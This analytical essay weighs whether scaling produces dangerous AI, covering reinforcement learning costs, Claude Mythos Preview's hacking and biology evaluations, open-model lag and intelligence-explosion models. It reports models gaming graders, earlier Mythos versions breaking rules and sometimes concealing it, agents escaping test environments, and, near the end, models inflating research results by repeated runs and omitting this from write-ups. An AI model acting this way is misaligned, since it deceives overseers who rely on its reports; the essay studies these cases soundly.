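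Ord thinks the returns on reinforcement learning are poor. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's AIME score against compute, but OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. From the slopes, Ord calculated that using 100 times as much compute when running the model raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raises it only from 33% to 66%. Raising the score from 20% to 80% through training would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. One reason is that a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took thousands of tokens. In pretraining, each token can supply up to 16 bits early on and a few bits later, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

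On this account, the early gains took little extra compute only because developers started with almost no reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by 9%. Once it equals pretraining compute, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase might be affordable, and that developers would then depend on having models work longer on each task, which adds a cost to every use.

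Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the numbers and how long the cost lasts. The slopes come from a few points on unlabelled axes, and better recipes can more than double them. Costs also fall quickly once a model has reached a given level of performance. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 cost about a third as much in total, despite its higher price per token. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold each year, so a task that costs $50,000 at first might cost $500 two years later. It warns that the cheaper models are often distilled, and that distilled models do better on tests than in general use.

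Epoch AI has the stronger argument on cost. Since Ord wrote, the ECI frontier has climbed nearly 16 points in under a year, with no sign of slowing. That doesn't refute the 10,000-fold estimate, because outsiders can't tell how much of the climb came from reinforcement learning, larger pretraining runs or longer answers. Falling costs also matter less for danger than for business, because a well-funded attacker may not need to wait for the price to drop.

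### Agent software

A reasoning model on its own only writes text. Agent software runs the model in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as a web search or a command, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This lets the model run its code, read the error message and try again. The software can also save notes to a file, which serve as memory when a task involves more text than the model can handle.

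OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, shows how much the surrounding software can add to a model's performance. A version of o1 wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and the software chose 50 to submit, partly by running them on tests. The entry scored 213 points, whereas 50 programs picked at random would have scored 156. With no selection but 10,000 submissions per problem, which no real contest allows, the score was 362, above the gold-medal line.

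Developers now also run several models together. Muse Spark has a mode in which agents reason in parallel, which uses more computing without making users wait much longer. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 has a similar feature called Agent Swarm. *Life After Llama*, an article on Meta's change of strategy, interprets both features as part of a wider pattern in which developers train models to direct other agents instead of training ever larger single models. Coordination, which developers first specified in hand-written instructions, thus becomes a skill that models learn through reinforcement learning.

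### How much human work each skill needs

Training environments supply the tasks this training needs. Each is a piece of software, real or simulated, with a program that grades the result. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business. Mathematics and coding environments came first, and those for office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, are growing fast. Builders struggle to produce more tasks without losing quality, and models keep exploiting flaws in the graders, which then need repair. Barber and Denain also cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. That is about twice the estimated computing cost of a frontier training run.

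Reasoning training would cost less if skill in one subject spread to all the others. Only about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed almost no benefit from reasoning, which suggests wide transfer. But test designers prefer questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning training. The gains were slight in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the same mathematics training improved one of the two models and worsened the other on many other tasks. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved one model's programming but did not generally improve its performance on other tasks.

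Five thousand problems is not many. When a program can grade the answers, teaching a model a new skill seems to depend more on buying tasks than on inventing methods, which fits the growth argument fairly well if money counts as scale. Other subjects need more people. Meta worked with over 1,000 physicians to prepare training data on health. Where nobody can grade an answer quickly, developers still need better methods, and OpenAI has worked on some for mathematical proofs. Dangerous skills differ in the same way, since software can check immediately whether a hacking attempt succeeded, while a laboratory result takes weeks.

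Dataconomy (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an investor in a company that builds training environments, was optimistic about the environments but pessimistic about reinforcement learning.

### How quickly others copied it

OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to keep its competitive advantage, but the advantage was brief. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after the first version of o1, and Epoch AI scores it at 139.7, above that first version and three points below the full o1. DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was built on, came out less than a month before R1 and scores 133.1. At the pace of models without reasoning training, a gain of that size took more than a year. Google released a reasoning model the day after R1, and Anthropic followed in February. This history is mixed evidence for the growth argument. Extending the old trend in mid-2024 would have badly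 underestimated the models of 2026, because one new method more than doubled the pace and at least four companies were scaling it up within six months of its appearance.

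## Tests of dangerous capabilities in current systems

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not sell to the public because the model was too good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave the model to a group of firms that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

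Mythos Preview bears directly on premise 4, which holds that growth will reach dangerous capabilities. If current models already have such capabilities, nobody needs to forecast their arrival. But this supports the growth argument only if developers produced those capabilities mainly by scaling up known methods, and tests of a finished model provide little evidence of how it was built.

### Deciding how much ability is too much

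Anthropic tests its models against thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It sets these in a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and reports on them in documents called system cards. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses a higher one if it can help teams backed by experts make new weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Other thresholds cover sabotage by the model itself and the automation of research.

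Testers can't ask volunteers to build weapons, so Anthropic uses safer stand-in tasks. It decides beforehand what score would count as notable. It runs the automated tests on several versions of the model, including one without safeguards, and reports the highest score, since a refusal would hide what the model can do.

Simplified tests work well when models fail them, because a model that can't do a simplified task almost certainly can't do the real one. If a model passes, the developer learns only that the test no longer rules out the danger. Mythos Preview passed so many tests that Anthropic relied instead on trends in the model's scores, which the company calls noisy, and on staff impressions, which it calls subjective.

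The thresholds also were not the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. The company states that its policy for managing catastrophic risk did not require it to do so.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI hacking since 2023, measures models against human experts. It has 96 short tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small system. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job and no security training, and the hardest usually require at least ten years of experience. AISI also builds simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site.

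### What Mythos Preview did

Hacking involves finding a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, and developing an exploit, which is an attack that uses the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Claude Mythos Preview, was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost useless at developing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

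That comparison makes the attacks look more varied and realistic than they were. The test left out the browser's outer layer of defences, and nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the model still did better than its predecessors. Overall, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

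Carlini and colleagues also report that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. When Anthropic published these results, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic kept most of the details secret and outsiders could check only a little of the evidence.

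Better evidence came in May, when academic researchers finished two harder tests, described in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the program that runs web pages' code in Chrome, with its security barrier switched on. Mythos Preview gained full control of that program through 21 of them. No other model did this with any of the flaws in the same set-up, though one did it with two when using its own special software. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 15 times. Anthropic ran the Claude models in both tests itself, but ExploitBench's makers verified the ExploitBench results.

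AISI tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step test The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10.

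With ten attempts each, chance could explain the rise from three completions to six. If the rise is real, it may reflect only a small improvement in how reliably a model completes each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need to get each one right 96.3% of the time to finish in 30% of attempts, and 98.4% of the time to finish in 60%. The steps vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough.

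### Whether the claims were exaggerated

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index, using a variant of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Sceptics had suspected Anthropic of using fear to advertise its product, pointing out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and that its release hadn't caused a catastrophe. Some of the comparisons showing similar scores had used the earlier version of Mythos Preview, or tests that both models had nearly maxed out.

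Most of these tests measure exploit development. Epoch AI thought there was much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that several AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter.

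The jump from two exploits to 181 looks much larger than a seven-month lead, partly because of the scoring. The Firefox result mostly reflects complete exploits, so a model that gets most of the way gets little credit. ExploitBench scores 16 separate abilities on the way to full control, and Opus 4.6 had already made some progress on it. This suggests that partial scores can give some warning of such a jump.

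### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Beren Millidge conjectures instead that Mythos Preview was the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. Hacking suits this kind of training very well, because a program can check whether an attack worked and there is a huge amount of free software to practise on. Millidge also points to the gains, which were very large in hacking, large in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. This is informed speculation, since Millidge has no inside knowledge of Anthropic.

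The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A developer can include security exercises in a model's general programming training without intending to make it good at hacking. Something like this happened at Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's account of its October 2026 model, whose ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as Moonshot added post-training. The company traced this ability to security-related material in its general training data and to security tasks among its reinforcement learning exercises.

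Moonshot then ran an experiment that Anthropic has not reported for its own model. It planned to publish K3.1 Pro's parameters for anyone to download, and to limit misuse it removed the security material from both stages of training while keeping the ordinary programming tasks. It also tested a version trained without the removal. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

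| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, security material removed | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

K3.1 Pro gained 57 percentage points over its predecessor with the security material and 48 points without it. More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore remained after the removal, which favours Anthropic's account. The removal looks more effective when measured by failures, because it doubled the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5% to 19%.

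The experiment has weaknesses. Moonshot may not have caught all the relevant material, because training a model to find ordinary bugs also teaches it to find security flaws. K3.1 Pro also started from K3's parameters, and Moonshot's changes couldn't undo what K3 had already learned. K3 itself supports Millidge's view, because it was a strong general model but weak at exploits. If general ability always brought hacking skill, K3 should have been better at hacking. The Decoder links this mismatch to allegations that Moonshot had distilled K3 from an American model.

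Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by disclosing whether Mythos Preview's training included security tasks, and how many. A stronger test would repeat Moonshot's experiment on Mythos Preview. Researchers could also train an older or smaller model on the same security exercises. If that model then matched Mythos Preview, the exercises would explain most of Mythos Preview's security ability. If it improved only a little, the larger or better base model would explain most of it.

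Which account is right affects how worrying growth is. If Anthropic is right, any developer that improves its models at programming will also improve them at hacking, even if it doesn't want to. If Millidge is right, a developer can leave most of the ability out, but one that wants it can add it cheaply to an existing model. Neither account requires a new learning algorithm, so both fit the claim that few large inventions remain.

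Anthropic found that its models' general capabilities rose 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had earlier. It attributes the gains it could identify to specific advances by its human researchers, which would probably count as coding advances, but it keeps the details secret. It also hasn't published the model's size or training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much larger it was than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview is strong evidence that a dangerous level of hacking skill was achievable, but for these reasons it is only weak evidence that scale alone was enough to achieve it.

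### How quickly open models follow

Anthropic kept control of Mythos Preview by keeping its parameters private. In June it released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to trusted partners. By October security professionals could apply for three levels of access to the company's strongest models.

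The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can't monitor its use, ban a customer or withdraw it, and users can train away its refusals. The lag between closed and open models is therefore roughly the time that defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the most capable open model at the time of the tests, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

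Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6. At the open models' prices, an attacker could afford the hundreds of attempts discussed earlier.

Kimi K3 followed in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found it significantly less capable than the newest frontier models. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in February, so on this measure K3 was about five months behind. K3 also completed the whole attack at least once.

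If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warned against that inference because its measurements predate any attempt to repeat the jump with an open model. In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models of this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. Moonshot's October results show how fast open models are improving. But the company ran its own test, so its scores can't be compared with AISI's, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

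Removing training data is one of the few precautions that still work after a model is published, because there is no filter to switch off. But it lowered K3.1 Pro's score by less than 10 points, and the model remained far better at hacking than K3. Anyone with enough computing power could also resume training on security tasks and restore some of what Moonshot had removed.

### From a simulated network to real damage

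AISI's test networks are easier targets than most real ones. The model starts with access to the network, no human defenders respond to it, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business systems, but can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Another outside tester reported that the model found no new exploits in a properly configured, up-to-date test system.

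Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. Evaluators cap the number of tokens to limit costs, and Mythos Preview was still improving on the simulated networks when it reached the 100-million-token cap. AISI suspects that tests with standard budgets now underestimate what models can do, because newer models make good use of extra time, whereas older ones soon got stuck. A state or a large criminal group could afford bigger budgets and better agent software than the testers used.

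Defenders have the same tools. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that had early access, claims that frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks (cited by Epoch AI). Attackers then race to exploit flaws before people install the fixes. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run but think attackers might have it at first.

No catastrophe has followed GPT-5.5's release, but this is only weak evidence that hacking skill doesn't immediately lead to severe harm, because the developer controls access to the model and can block suspicious users. Epoch AI expects that if Mythos Preview's abilities became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. DeepMind defines severe harm as significant harm to humanity, which might include a lasting failure of power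 or payment systems but not a string of break-ins at small companies.

### How long a task models can finish

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. This puts models on a common scale, whereas a test score covers only one set of tasks. METR, a research organisation, published its latest estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It estimates that horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, whereas the figure in March 2025 was about an hour.

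At that pace the horizon would pass a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, in nine or ten months. That length matters because serious attacks and research projects take weeks. But METR's figure is for tasks that a program can score, and a model may do worse when goals are vague or other people are working against it. The 50% success standard is also a poor guide to some dangers, because an attacker who can retry freely needs much less reliability than that, while one with a single attempt needs much more.

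AISI applies the method to hacking, with a stricter standard of 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that hacking horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI can no longer measure the strongest models properly, because its longest task takes a person 12 hours and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep success rates low enough to measure.

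These trends measure capability over time, so they don't show how much of the growth came from larger training runs and how much from reasoning training, better data or agent software.

### Help with biological weapons

Progress in biology has been slower, and the evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic asked over a dozen experts to probe Mythos Preview on every stage of making a weapon and to rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning specific, useful information that saves an expert time. Two biologists gave a 3, meaning the model's help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a median of 2 would be a meaningful sign of ability at its lower threshold.

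The experts said the model could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session. They also found that it tended to propose needlessly complicated plans, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and built on a user's bad ideas without questioning them.

The company also ran a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no experience with weapons, wrote a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus, a procedure already described in the scientific literature. They had up to 16 hours. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail:

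| Group | Size | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

A control group of six with only the internet did significantly worse than the group using Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical errors notable. Even the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical errors, so it would have failed.

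With groups this small, a difference of one or two errors may mean little. Opus 4.6 was newer and stronger than Opus 4.5, yet its group made more errors, perhaps because the group had three days for the work instead of four. In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological agent. Graders found technical gaps in even the best plans and judged the results no better than those from earlier models.

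These trials don't measure the lower threshold directly, because that threshold concerns people with an undergraduate degree and all the participants had PhDs. Novices might gain more, since several experts noticed that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people are also worst at spotting mistakes in fields they don't know. A novice could follow a confidently worded but wrong instruction that a biologist would question. Writing a protocol is also much easier than carrying it out, and Anthropic stresses that even experts with a perfect protocol would find this virus hard to produce.

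Results are more alarming on tests whose questions have right answers. On a test of virology problems with images, Mythos Preview scored 57%, while the experts used as the human baseline averaged 22%. On a task of predicting and designing genetic sequences, it ranked in the top quarter of 57 skilled people, though below the best of them. The contrast with the protocol trial shows that exam scores prove little about performance on a long practical task, where one bad decision can ruin the rest of the work.

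Anthropic is unsure whether Mythos Preview crosses its lower threshold, and it applies strong safeguards as if it did. It believes the model's poor scientific judgement keeps it below the higher threshold. Biology skills also improved far less than hacking skills between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Scores on two long virology tasks rose only from 0.79 to 0.81 and from 0.91 to 0.94, although the second left little room for improvement. We would expect roughly this pattern if reasoning training drives fast progress, because exploits are much easier to check than laboratory work. The difference also makes growth in hacking skill a poor guide to how soon a model could help a novice make a weapon.

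### Capability without intent

AI agents have already left test environments meant to contain them. This ability is worrying, but it doesn't show what the agents were trying to achieve.

Anthropic investigated several cases in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke rules during internal use. It is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish a user's task by means the user didn't want, rather than pursuing a hidden goal. In rare cases the model also tried to conceal what it had done. Through monitoring, Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, and none in the final version.

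Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview is both its best-behaved model so far and probably the one whose misbehaviour poses the greatest risk. Better training can make mistakes rarer, as it seems to have done here, but scaling up a model's abilities leads people to give it harder jobs, more access and less supervision, so the remaining mistakes can do more damage. Heavy use also adds to the risk. Even an error rate of one in a million sessions would produce one incident a day at a million sessions a day.

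## Whether AI systems can make the remaining advances themselves

As long as people have to make the remaining coding advances, the number of advances left gives a rough idea of how long they will take. Ten advances would take a decade at one a year, but less than a year if AI systems could make one a month. In that case, dangerous systems could arrive soon even if scaling up current models isn't enough to produce them.

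AI companies already give their models part of this work. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic figures showing that by August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Tom Davidson, who studies automated AI research at Forethought, thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may be driving the biggest innovations today. A company with an AI that matched those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

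### Feedback with fixed hardware

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the chips it already has, and those researchers then improve the software again. The usual model of this loop keeps the number of chips fixed and asks whether progress speeds up or slows down. The answer depends on a single quantity:

**r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input**

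If doubling all the research ever done also doubles efficiency, *r* is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, *r* is 2.

Once AI does all the research, a doubling of efficiency doubles the speed of research. But ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more research than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Putting the two together:

**time for the next doubling = (2^(1/r) / 2) × time for the last one**

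If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. People call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so software keeps improving but ever more slowly.

The formula can't hold forever. If *r* were 2 and the first doubling took six months, it would imply infinitely many doublings in less than two years. Davidson and Houlden therefore built a version for Forethought that accounts for how far software is from its limits and how much less each extra researcher adds when many work at once.

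Published estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1, and Epoch AI calls them very uncertain. One reason is that nobody knows how fast software improves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that research input doubles every year. The estimates of software progress discussed earlier would then give these values:

| Software gain a year | Where the figure comes from | r |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | Anson Ho's judgement, 2026 | 3.3 |
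| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.6 |
| 2.23× | Extrapolation from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments | 1.2 |
| 1.37× | The same, without the growing advantage of old inventions | 0.45 |

An explosion looks much more likely under Ho's higher estimate of software progress than under the threefold figure. But the value drops below 1 if we exclude the gains from running old inventions, such as the transformer, at ever larger scale.

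### The compute objection

There is a good reason to leave those gains out. Past software progress took place while training compute was growing fast, and some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. In an explosion with fixed hardware, training runs couldn't grow much, so progress from this source would nearly stop. An estimate of *r* from past data would then be too high.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the objection with made-up numbers. Mixture-of-experts might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 when first discovered, and by a factor of 4 after training runs had grown a thousandfold. On a logarithmic scale, the added compute would account for more than nine-tenths of the final gain.

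Davidson accepts that this lowers *r* but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure progress by comparing a new model with the algorithms of a few months or a year ago, not a decade ago. Last year's algorithms already include the transformer, so its growing advantage cancels out of the comparison. Only newer inventions can exaggerate the result, and only by as much as compute grew in the meantime.

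Davidson's example, whose numbers are again invented, goes like this. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. To match the new model, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP:

10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3× gain

To find out what the new algorithms would be worth without extra compute, the company should train them with only 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model:

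(2.5 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 2.5× gain

The corrected gain lowers *r* by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.6 would fall to 1.2, still high enough for an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which is too low.

The reasoning is sound, but the size of the correction depends on a guess. If the second figure were 1.5× instead of 2.5×, *r* would fall by two-thirds. Davidson asks companies to publish the real numbers, which they could get by training their new algorithms at last year's scale. The reply also doesn't defend every estimate of *r*, because some published ones use the threefold figure from the 2024 statistical study, which covers more than a decade of fast-growing compute.

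Limited computing power could also slow the research itself. According to Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, many ideas work in small models and then disappoint in large ones. A million AI systems doing research with a fixed number of chips would soon have far more ideas than they could test in large models. Other ideas look worthwhile only at that scale. Epoch AI suggests, for example, that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

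AI systems doing research might get round this by finding methods that help a great deal at existing scale, or many small improvements that add up. They might also focus on data and training tasks, which seem to account for much of recent software progress and may depend less on scale. Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, suspects that the first two approaches are hard, since people would otherwise have found such methods already. Ho expects automation to speed up progress, but puts the chance of a gain of five orders of magnitude within a year at only about 15%.

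### Dividing research among many copies

Millions of AI researchers would help only if there were different useful work for each of them. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams doing the same research discover no more than one team would. In the standard models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

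Trammell's model therefore adds a ceiling:

**effective research = the smaller of (total research effort, effort that can usefully run at once)**

Better tools raise the ceiling. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar for AI research. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the outcome still depends on *r*. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion happens later. If it rises more slowly than technology as a whole, automation raises the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating. On this account, an *r* above 1 is necessary for an explosion but may not be sufficient.

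Some steps in AI research have to be done one after another. Suppose each new experiment takes two weeks and has to build on the result of the last. That allows 26 rounds a year, whether a hundred researchers are working or a billion. To improve efficiency by five orders of magnitude in a year, they would need a 56% gain in every round. Faster chips, or experiments that give an answer sooner, would allow more rounds.

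Trammell also gives reasons to think the ceiling might be high. AI systems doing research can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training, so the switch from people to machines could bring a large one-time jump. Each copy could also get better at choosing which experiments to run, which helps without adding researchers. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

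Nobody has measured how many AI agents can usefully work on the same problem at once. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the available data already count against an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. One piece of evidence comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. At that rate, each tenfold increase in token use brings about 25% more experiments.

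The comparison probably makes the loop look weaker than it is, because a company may use tokens freely on tasks of little value, and a count of experiments doesn't measure whether AI helped researchers choose better ones. But if the supply of chips limited the number of experiments, the figures support the compute objection, because more AI labour would run into the same limit. Naam calls for better data and mentions that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

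*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues against the idea that large numbers of agents could make up for a weak self-improvement loop. In the experiments Naam examined, extra agents solved problems faster but did much less to bring harder problems within reach, and the benefit shrank quickly as their number grew. Naam extends those curves to a billion agents and gets a tiny fraction of the gain that models of an intelligence explosion assume. This extrapolation is enormous, and as uncertain as the ones the essay criticises. The introduction also mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem (a famous question about the mathematics of fluids), which many people credit to a large group of agents. The problem was hard, but the result doesn't show how far ten agents would have got.

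### Asking AI to invent a training method

All these models depend on AI being able to do the research. AI often can when a program can score the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, including making a GPT-2-sized model quicker to train and using weaker models to train stronger ones. These count as coding advances, even if small ones. It is much harder to test whether AI can come up with a new and important method.

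One approach is to see whether a model can match a recent human invention that it has never read about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, and asked them to develop a better method. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

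Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. After similar amounts of training time, it achieved 15% of the gain. The method also seems to have been a copy of older ones. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they couldn't make progress, they repeatedly ran nearly identical training runs and kept the best score. The best of ten runs of a useless method will typically score about one and a half standard deviations above the average by luck alone. The models' working shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Anyone who relied on such reports would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time that automation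 saves.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Epoch AI could no longer test whether they could invent SDPO themselves. They did better than older models but still didn't match the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing SDPO, which it did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both still bottlenecks. The test covers only one invention, though, so it can't measure how often AI would succeed across the field.

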